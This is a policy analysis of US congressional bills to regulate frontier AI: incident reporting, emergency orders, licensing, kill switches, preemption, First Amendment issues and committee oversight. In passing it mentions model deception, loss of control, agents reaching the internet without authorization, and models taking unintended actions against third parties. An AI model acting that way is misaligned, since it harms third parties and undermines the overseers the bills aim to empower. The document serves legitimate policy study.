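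As an exception to these protections, any agency could use a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. It is unclear whether the commerce secretary, who would receive the reports, could use one to restrict a model as he did in June. If he could, a developer might have a reason to describe its incidents as mildly as the law allowed.

Commerce could subpoena records and witnesses to check whether a developer had complied. The maximum penalty would be $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, such as a late report. But the bill would not give the department the right to run a model for testing or to stop its release. It would only slightly reduce the mismatch between expertise and power, by sending information to the department that includes CAISI.

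Moran introduced the bill, H.R. 9477, on June 25, 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents reached the internet. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists one sponsor and no amendments.

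## Bills in Congress that would create a frontier AI regulator

Several bills in Congress would go further than the AI Incident Reporting Act by letting officials test or stop frontier models. Three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block a dangerous model, a fourth would give the Department of Homeland Security shutdown powers, and a fifth, from 2025, would make developers submit to tests by the Energy Department. Neither chamber appears to have voted on any of them. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

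### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the earliest of the three Commerce proposals. They started in June with a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which also covered schools, jobs and research. It would have established CAISI in law with a long list of duties but little new power. For example, CAISI would have studied AI security using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information" and private auditors' reports.

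The draft would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents, and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). It would also have protected whistleblowers from retaliation.

On July 23 the two sponsors introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with two more members from each party. Unlike the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves out CAISI and gives most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. It also cuts the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and drops the whistleblower protections, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The largest addition is a power to suspend a model in an emergency. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy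 and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee.

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier keeps the duties of the one above it in this table.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
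| Large frontier | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Register; publish and follow a risk plan; hire an auditor every year; report quarterly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier | Has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed private organization to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

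A developer must pass both the revenue and spending thresholds to move up a tier. A developer that had spent $20 billion on training but sold nothing would need neither a risk plan nor an audit, though it would still have to report incidents. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if more efficient training gave cheaper models dangerous capabilities.

### Audits and the standard they apply

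The annual audit for large developers covers whether the company followed its own risk plan. The assessment for very large developers also covers whether the plan was good enough, which auditors under the White House accord do not have to judge. The assessor would report to the under secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the assessor would have another seven to judge them. The company would then publish a redacted version of the report.

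The bill defines an adequate level of protection as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It counts a risk as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Suppose an assessor thinks a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills a million people, an expected loss of 100 lives. If the assessor also expects the model to save 1,000 lives through better medicine, the release could pass, although many people would refuse that gamble.

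The developer would choose and pay its assessor, an arrangement that gave credit-rating agencies a reason to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis. To counter this, the bill sets independence rules for assessors and puts their licenses at risk if a model they approved proves unsafe. But it shields them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing their license would be the main penalty they faced.

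*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes the under secretary in a single line of its definitions. That official would have to issue several sets of rules within 180 days. The bill authorizes fees only to cover the cost of registration and provides no other money for the office.

### How an emergency order would work

Under section 8, the secretary of commerce could restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The timetable runs from the day the company receives the order:

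1. On day 0 a provisional order takes effect. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close.
2. By day 10 the company has to request a hearing if it wants one.
3. By day 40 the secretary has to rule on a request made on the last day. At the hearing the secretary must show adequate evidence for the order.
4. On day 45 the provisional order lapses, unless the secretary has issued a final order with written findings. The provisional order can also lapse earlier, seven days after the ruling on a hearing request.

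A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it after making new findings. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside as arbitrary or unlawful. Before a final order, courts could review a provisional order only on a claim that the section or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. This is a serious gap because a provisional order as short as the June controls on Anthropic's models, which lasted 18 days, would end before any ordinary review could begin.

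In other respects the bill would have given Anthropic more protection than it had in June. The secretary would have to explain the basis for an order, state what would end it and send a copy to Congress within three days. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except under Section 8. However, the June letter cited possible diversion to foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department could argue that export controls imposed for that reason fall outside that ban, so a court might have to decide the real reason for the controls.

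### Trahan's revision

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19 and said the full text would follow, according to a statement carried by Targeted News Service. The main change is that the revision would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas.

Hashim and colleagues still consider the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three Commerce proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It relies on independent assessors and still lets the government block dangerous models. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, though Trahan has said they are still talking. She may have made the bill easier for Democrats and safety groups to support while losing the Republican sponsor who gave the July version its best chance of passing.

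### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would evaluate the models. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Their view fits the GPT-5.6 case, but a statute could add published criteria, which OpenAI did not have.

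Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on November 19 and had a discussion draft by early December. It is the only one of the three Commerce proposals with a Republican sponsor in its current form. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week, so Republican interest may extend beyond the listed sponsors.

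The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous release. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that violations would bring civil penalties and that the secretary could use emergency power in cases of "serious and immediate danger".

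Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. Under ordinary negligence law, Hugging Face would probably have to show that OpenAI was careless in letting its agents reach the internet. Liability for the action itself would make the case depend more on the harm than on OpenAI's conduct. One important detail is whether a developer would also be responsible for a customer who had removed its safeguards.

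The draft's most unusual provision would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow or limit the inputs to development. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check than a limit on capabilities, because a company can count its chips. But METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that capabilities can grow faster even if officials control one input. A capability limit would need an agreed measure of progress, and a developer might slow down only on the tests that officials used.

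Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although the emergency power would apply almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. The July FRONTIER Act has a similar delay. Its licensing rules alone could take six months, and very large developers would have up to a year to hire an assessor after the under secretary licensed the first suitable one.

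### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 with Nathaniel Moran, the sponsor of the incident reporting bill. The act would require companies to be able to shut down the most powerful models. It would also let Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. A company could owe up to $2 million a day for not having a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. A shutdown order could not stop copies from running if other people had already downloaded or stolen them.

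Senator Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing program and to supply the model's weights, code and training data on request. A company that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and before then the department would recommend a permanent system. The bill does not appear to have left committee.

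The table compares the proposals as of December 5, 2026. The FRONTIER column describes the July text unless it mentions the revision.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | H.R. 9925 in committee; revision summarized in November | Announced December 3 | Discussion draft | Introduced July 2026 | Introduced September 2025 |
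| Agency | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce, including CAISI | Homeland Security, with CISA writing rules | Energy |
| Trigger | Training compute; more duties for bigger companies | Release of an advanced model | Internal use or release of a frontier model | Models and emergencies that CISA defines | Training compute |
| Compelled tests | Private assessments of very large developers | Independent evaluations | Tests by government evaluators | None reported | Tests by the department |
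| Disclosure to government | Incidents, risk summaries and assessments | Information for approval | Incidents; evaluators also work inside the company | None reported | Weights, code and data on request |
| Disclosure to the public | Risk plan, model reports and redacted audits | None reported | More transparency promised | None reported | None required |
| Power to block | Emergency orders | No release without approval | Can block a release; emergency halts | Can order a shutdown in an emergency | Only if the developer does not take part |
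| Court review | Mostly limited to final orders | Ordinary review of agency action, unless the bill changes it | Same default; sponsors promise due process | Same default | Same default |
| Effect on state law | Bars some new duties; the revision leaves stronger laws alone | Leaves stronger laws alone | Leaves stronger laws alone | None reported | None reported |

### One dangerous model under each bill

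A hypothetical developer has $6 billion in revenue and $15 billion in AI spending over three years. It has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to sell it in ten days. The model can guide a novice through most of the steps for making a dangerous virus when its safeguards are off, and testers need a day to get the same help when they are on. Nobody has misused or stolen the model yet. In this example, each bill's rules are already in force.

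The June draft counted a failure of a model's safeguards as a critical safety incident, so the developer might have had to report the test. The deadline was 15 days, so the report could have arrived five days after the release. The draft also gave Commerce no emergency power to stop the sale.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the same test would probably not count as an incident. The bill limits the term to events such as a loss of control, stolen weights, actual catastrophic harm, or serious deception by the model. The developer would publish its risk assessment when it released the model. A private assessor who thought the danger was imminent would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then block the release. The bill defines imminence in terms of a "present or impending" risk, which is easier to prove than an impending attack. But if neither the assessor nor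 CAISI had seen the result, the secretary might not learn of it in time.

Schiff's bill would instead require the developer to obtain approval, so officials could keep the model off the market by withholding approval, without having to prove an emergency. The SAFE AI Act would probably reveal the problem earliest, because government evaluators would test the model before employees started to use it. The secretary could then block the release. If the company released a model that later acted against a third party in a way nobody intended, the victim could also use the liability rule. That rule might not apply if a criminal deliberately used the model to make a virus.

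Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could probably do little about the test result until CISA's rules treated it as an emergency. The act's powers are better suited to a model that is already out of control than to one that gives dangerous advice on request. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could run its own tests and would be well placed to keep the results secret. But a developer that cooperated fully could apparently still release a model that failed, because the bill penalizes developers only for refusing to take part and sets no passing score.

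### The arguments over licensing

If tests are slow or unclear, a licensing requirement keeps the developer from releasing the model, whereas an emergency power allows the release unless officials can show that the model is dangerous. Licensing therefore appeals more to people who think a single release could do irreversible harm. Opponents see the delay as its main flaw, because cautious officials may worry more about approving a dangerous model than about holding back one that would have helped patients or network defenders.

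Opponents also argue that large companies can afford a long approval process while new competitors cannot. The revenue thresholds in the FRONTIER Act address that concern but leave out laboratories without sales. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that OpenAI openly supported licensing powerful models in 2023, but describes a later shift toward rules that make companies write and publish safety plans. Such rules need fewer expert officials and leave companies free to improve their methods.

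Under any of these systems, a shortage of staff may limit the regulator more than its legal powers do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on an earlier blueprint for regulation, argues that requiring CAISI's review would constrain developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with every release. If five developers each submitted four major models a year, CAISI would face 20 reviews, not counting updates. Its past output suggests it could manage that number, but deciding whether to allow a release would require much stronger evidence than an advisory report does.

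The institute also suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This supports the SAFE AI Act's approach. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes private assessment, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that competing verifiers would keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. Private firms can pay higher salaries than the government, but nearly all their customers would be the companies they assess.

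Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published the draft in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. A new law can do this if it creates a narrow power and stops officials from using broader ones. Anthropic still has a fair reason to want limits, since the June order took its models offline without a published standard or a deadline. The FRONTIER Act is meant to provide both a blocking power and limits on its use, so a developer's response to it is a reasonable test of whether the developer wants a clear process or just fewer restrictions.

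The coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation wants, at minimum, a law under which the government sets mandatory safety standards and companies must undergo independent audits. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting that minimum, while the revised FRONTIER Act falls short on standards.

### State laws and preemption

California and New York already have frontier AI laws that resemble the disclosure parts of the FRONTIER Act. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.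 Neither law gives the state the right to test models or requires developers to get a license before releasing them.

Developers want one national rule because they usually train a single model for the whole country. If states adopted conflicting requirements, the strictest large state could in practice set the rule for everyone. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the July bill as a national framework for this reason. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found support for preemption in the industry and the administration, but opposition from Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican.

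Congress has been reluctant to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The June draft would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption was so broad that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

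The July FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal law. The bill does not list whistleblower protection among the restricted subjects, so California's whistleblower rules would survive, although the bill has no such rules itself.

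The bill does not define "new," which may cause disputes over which state laws the clause covers. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* interprets the clause as covering new state laws, which would leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act unaffected. But the clause also bars states from enforcing new obligations, so a developer could argue that any duty beyond the federal ones is new, regardless of when the state adopted it. Congress could avoid that dispute by naming the state laws it meant to keep.

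A strong federal law would strengthen the case for preempting some state laws, since filing the same incident report with three governments would add little safety. That case is weaker while the federal duties exist only in draft. The latest versions of all three Commerce proposals leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

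### The First Amendment objection

Requiring approval before a model's release may also be challenged as unconstitutional. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, government orders that stop speech before anyone hears it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state that licensed films had to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow prompt review by a judge. If releasing a model counts as speech, the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review would be hard to defend. The exception for constitutional claims helps, but it covers challenges to the section and the secretary's authority, and may not cover a claim that a particular order was unconstitutional.

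Developers can cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government can cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which another appeals court agreed that code could be speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. A model's weights seem more like that program than an essay, since nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers.

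A model's answers raise a different problem because people read them, so they may count as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Other judges may disagree, and users could also claim a right to receive information.

The type of danger may therefore affect the outcome. Officials who block a model because it can break into computers on its own are controlling what the software does. If they block it because it explains how to make a biological virus, their reason depends on the content of its answers, and courts usually review such restrictions more strictly. Preventing a deadly attack is about as strong a reason as a government can have, but officials would still need to show that a narrower measure, such as filtering those answers, would not be enough.

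Developers could also challenge compulsory publication in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report their policies on categories such as hate speech. A developer could cite that case against a duty to publish its opinions about catastrophic risk. A rule requiring test results and incident dates would be less vulnerable to such a challenge, because courts give the government more latitude to require factual disclosures from businesses. These objections seem more likely to shape a release law than to prevent one.

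### Which agency should do the work

Commerce already has CAISI, testing agreements with the main developers, and staff who know how to measure what a model can do. Three current proposals would build on these resources, and a bill in the previous Congress would have done so by creating an AI Safety Review Office inside the department. But Commerce also promotes American exports, which conflicts with warning the world that an American model is unsafe. The secretary might also be tempted to use safety powers as leverage in a dispute with a company.

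The FRONTIER Act gives little protection against either problem. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary and could issue an emergency order even if the under secretary objected. If the secretary had published methods for judging the danger, a final order would have to include a technical assessment that applied them. But the bill does not require the secretary to publish such methods, so the secretary could avoid this requirement by not publishing any.

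The Energy Department is better suited to testing that involves secrets, because its weapons laboratories already handle them. The laboratories also employ biologists and cybersecurity experts, so the department could test for more than nuclear risk. But it has less experience with commercial products that change every few months, and it works with leading AI companies on using their models for science. A system centered on classified laboratories could also give the public less information than it gets now.

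The Atomic Energy Commission illustrates the risk of having one agency both promote and regulate a technology. It did both for nuclear power until critics persuaded Congress that it was too close to the industry. In 1974, Congress split it up and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to handle safety. The promotional and research work eventually went to the Energy Department.

Senator Bernie Sanders's September bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A new agency could have a single mission and hire specialists from the start. But it would need time to find staff, secure buildings and write rules, and a Cabinet secretary would be no more independent of the president than the commerce secretary is. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead use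 the Department of Homeland Security for shutdowns, and an outline from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would preempt state laws on catastrophic risk and have frontier developers report to the department.

Commerce is probably the most practical home for the next few years, mainly because any other agency would have to borrow or rebuild CAISI's expertise. The Energy Department could run the classified tests, as it already does by agreement. Congress could reduce the conflict of interest by giving the head of the testing office a fixed term and its own budget. It could also require the office to publish its methods and send its findings to Congress before the secretary can edit them.

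## Congressional committees and the reach of science and technology oversight

Each of these bills normally has to get through committee before either chamber votes on it, and Congress divides AI among its committees almost as widely as the executive branch divides it among agencies. A committee's legislative jurisdiction determines which bills it can handle, and its oversight jurisdiction determines which programs it can investigate. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology has the jurisdiction closest to federal AI testing, and on June 25, 2026, it voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would put CAISI into law. It has much less authority over the NSA, export controls or the developers themselves.

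### What the CAISI bill would authorize

Jay Obernolte introduced the House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on June 18 with one Democrat and three other Republicans. The House Science Committee worked from a revised text, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would have the commerce secretary establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. This would rename the office again but keep the acronym CAISI.

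Most of the bill would write CAISI's current work into law. The center would make voluntary agreements with developers for classified or unclassified tests of cyberattack risks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would evaluate American and foreign models, help NIST develop voluntary standards and check whether companies followed them. It could also work with similar institutes abroad, such as Britain's, but not with those of foreign adversaries.

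Some provisions would strengthen CAISI's position within the government. CAISI would have 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, based on their characteristics and capabilities. The NSA's threshold under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so the definition would give developers a public account of the capabilities that concern federal testers, though it would not tell them whether the NSA would designate their model. CAISI's director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. This would address much of the administration's stated reason for moving CAISI officials to the White House, while keeping the center at NIST.

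The bill gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". A developer could still refuse a test, and the center could do nothing about a model that failed one. The director would have no fixed term. The director "may" publish evaluations, but the bill would not stop the White House from telling CAISI to keep them private, as it did in June.

The confidentiality clause in H.R. 9363 could matter more than the bill's supporters seem to have noticed. It would bar any government from using information that a developer gave CAISI to regulate the developer's related activities. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified in July that CAISI made risk assessments for his department, including in the Anthropic case. The bill does not make clear whether CAISI's test results count as information from the developer or as CAISI's own work. BIS could base another such order on them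 only if they are CAISI's own work. The AI Incident Reporting Act offers developers similar protection but makes an exception for risks to national security and public safety, and H.R. 9363 has no such exception. The clause would probably make companies more willing to cooperate, but it might also force officials who learned of a danger through a voluntary test to prove it again some other way.

Each year the commerce secretary would report to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee on CAISI's budget, goals and staffing gaps, on foreign competition, and on new capabilities that could affect national security. The report would not have to list the models CAISI had tested, what it found or which developers had declined testing. A committee could still ask for this information, because the confidentiality clause bars making a company's information public but has no provision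 on withholding it from Congress.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, twice what CAISI receives now. An authorization only permits spending, and the appropriations committees decide each year how much of it to propose. The center's legal basis would expire five years after enactment, which could be before the funding authorization ends. If the bill became law on December 31, 2026, the legal basis would expire three months into fiscal 2032, with nine months of the funding authorization left.

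### The vote and what has happened since

Obernolte thought his own bill gave CAISI too little money and too little freedom to hire. At the markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill, he offered one amendment to raise the authorization to $100 million a year and another to remove a cap of 15 on the specialists CAISI could hire outside normal federal pay rules. He withdrew both and, Roll Call reported, admitted that nobody yet knew how much money the center needed. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that even the higher figure might be too low, but that he did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill". He presumably expected trouble over money later in the process.

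The House Science Committee adopted three substantive amendments by voice vote at the markup, according to its record. They added work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and trends in autonomous AI research and development. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, proposed the last of these. His amendment looks more important since METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, because it would require a federal office to follow the subject. It would not give that office the right to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

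None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). H.R. 9363 does not appear to have had a floor vote since. The Senate Commerce Committee has its own version, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a broader bill with a section on CAISI, so the two chambers would also have to agree on a text.

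In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), which, like H.R. 9363, would have put a federal AI center into law. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed that bill, but it died when the Congress ended. H.R. 9363 will also die in January unless it becomes law first. Its best chance this year may be as part of a larger bill. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which it would amend, became law as part of a defense authorization bill.

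Two easy committee votes in two years suggest that hardly anyone objects to a voluntary testing center, but also that the leaders who control floor time have not considered it urgent. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*) and will take over the committee chairs in January. They could quickly pass the same bill again. They might also decide that a voluntary center is no longer enough.

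### Why the Science Committee had the bill

House Rule X divides subjects among the standing committees. It explicitly places NIST under the Science Committee's jurisdiction, along with the National Science Foundation and scientific research and development generally. CAISI is part of NIST and does its testing as measurement research, so the House referred H.R. 9363 to the Science Committee alone.

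The rule also affects what sponsors put in their bills. A power to stop companies from selling a product is a regulation of commerce, which belongs to the Energy and Commerce Committee. That committee therefore has the lead on Obernolte's FRONTIER Act. H.R. 8516, a wider AI bill that would also establish CAISI, went to several committees at once, according to its Bill Sponsor page. Each extra committee can stall a bill, so a member who wants quick action from the Science Committee has a reason to keep a bill voluntary, whatever their view of regulation.

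The committee's oversight extends beyond the subjects it can legislate on. In 1974 the House gave it a "special oversight" function, a duty to study a subject across the whole government even where other committees write the laws. SpaceRef's *House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology Oversight Plan* (2011) quotes the wording at the time, which made the committee responsible for "reviewing and studying, on a continuing basis, all laws, programs, and Government activities" involving nonmilitary research and development.

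This language plainly covers CAISI and the Energy Department's civilian research. Because it concerns government activities, it covers what federal agencies do with OpenAI's models but not research inside OpenAI. It is less clear whether the NSA's tests under Executive Order 14409 are "nonmilitary." The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, but the tests measure commercial products that hospitals and banks will use. The committee could argue that designing such tests is civilian measurement research. The NSA would probably reply that secret tests of hacking ability are national security work, and other committees would have an interest in agreeing.

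### The other committees with a claim

The table shows the main House committees with a hold on frontier AI, and the Senate committees that cover similar ground.

| House committee | What it covers | Closest Senate counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Science, Space, and Technology | NIST, CAISI and civilian federal research | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Energy and Commerce | Interstate commerce and consumer protection, including the FTC | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
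| Oversight and Government Reform | Management of the government, with power to investigate any subject | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Homeland Security | The Department of Homeland Security, including CISA | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Armed Services | The Defense Department and military research | Armed Services |
| Foreign Affairs | Export controls | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs |
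| Intelligence | The intelligence agencies, including the NSA | Select Committee on Intelligence |

The Senate divides the subject among committees a little less than the House does. Its Commerce Committee handles both NIST and consumer products, so it could write a single bill that both funded CAISI and gave it power over companies. The Senate usually sends a whole bill to the committee whose jurisdiction covers the most of it, while the House often divides a bill among several committees.

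During 2026, every House committee in the table had grounds to oversee some aspect of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI tested Anthropic's safeguards, which falls under the Science Committee. Energy and Commerce could ask about Fable 5 because it was a consumer product. The June order that took it off the market was an export control, which falls under Foreign Affairs. The NSA was using a version of Mythos on military and foreign networks, a matter for Intelligence and Armed Services. Homeland Security could ask how hospitals and power companies would get access to the model for defense, and the Oversight Committee could ask why so many agencies were involved. Financial Services had an interest because it handles the Defense Production Act, which the defense secretary had threatened to use against Anthropic in February.

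A committee that wanted to know whether the June order was justified would need CAISI's test results, BIS's reasoning and any intelligence about foreign users. Only the Oversight Committee has a mandate that clearly covers all three, and it would have trouble getting the intelligence.

Shared jurisdiction has some value because an agency that satisfies one friendly chair must still answer to the others. But it also leads to many general hearings. A Science subcommittee held one on the Chinese company DeepSeek in April 2025, where Fist (2025) testified. That September, an Oversight subcommittee, which also held the hearing of December 2, 2026, heard testimony on "the future of artificial intelligence" from witnesses including Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution (Turner Lee, 2025, *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*).

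### What a committee can make people do

Most oversight starts with a hearing or a letter, and witnesses usually appear voluntarily. In January 2026, the House Science Committee held a hearing on the administration's AI Action Plan with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as the only witness. The committee's briefing paper for the hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), asked which parts of the plan fell within the committee's jurisdiction. *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*, delivered at the hearing, praised CAISI's report on DeepSeek and called the center a "crucial hub for technical AI expertise" within the government. Five months later, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews.

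If someone refuses to answer, the committee can issue a subpoena for testimony or documents. A majority of its members must approve, unless they have delegated the power to the chair. A private company that defies a subpoena can be prosecuted for contempt or sued. In October 2015, a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising website, for records on how it screened ads for sex trafficking. He refused, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue, and in August 2016 a federal judge ordered him to comply. The documents showed that Backpage had edited ads to remove signs of crime, and Congress changed the law in 2018. A committee could also subpoena the parts of OpenAI's incident report that Senator Hawley complained were redacted. If OpenAI resisted as Backpage did, the models involved would be out of date by the time the committee received the documents.

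Subpoenas work less well against the executive branch because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute contempt, and it is unlikely to charge an official who followed the president's instructions. But after the majority changes in January, a Democratic chair could subpoena answers to the five senators' August questions about the testing framework.

Courts require a congressional investigation to have a legislative purpose. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that Congress has no general power to expose people's private affairs and that an inquiry must serve a legitimate task of Congress. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), it repeated that Congress may not use subpoenas for law enforcement, which belongs to the other branches. A committee seeking a developer's test results to help draft a testing law would easily meet this standard, but not if it sought them to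 prove that the developer had committed a crime or to punish it for its politics. In practice, judges rarely question a plausible legislative purpose, and a committee could easily show one because several AI bills are pending.

A congressional committee cannot order a company to change a model. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can alter people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A committee chair can embarrass a chief executive into promising a fix, but that promise has no more legal force than the promises in the White House accord.

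In practice, committees also cannot test models themselves. House rules let them demand "books, records, correspondence, memoranda, papers, and documents". A committee might argue that a file of model weights is a record, but a court could well see the demand as an attempt to seize the product. Even if the committee won, it would have no secure computers to run the model on and nobody qualified to test it. It could more sensibly demand the results of tests that CAISI or the developer had already done.

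Congress can attach conditions to an agency's funding, for example by barring the Commerce Department from using its funds to move CAISI out of NIST, and it can require regular reports. Both normally need a law, which a single committee can propose but not enact. A committee can act alone by asking the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, for a study. GAO gives requests from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as those from the chair, so requesting a study is one of the few tools the minority party keeps. GAO has a legal right to most agencies' records but not to a private developer's, and it cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence.

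### Four ways to extend science and technology oversight

The proposals differ a good deal in how many people have to agree to them.

| Proposal | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A statutory CAISI that reports to Congress | A statute |
| Wider use of the Science Committee's special oversight | Nothing new; a House resolution to broaden the rule |
| A revived Office of Technology Assessment | Funding in an appropriations law; the office's founding statute still exists |
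| A Senate select committee on AI | A Senate resolution |
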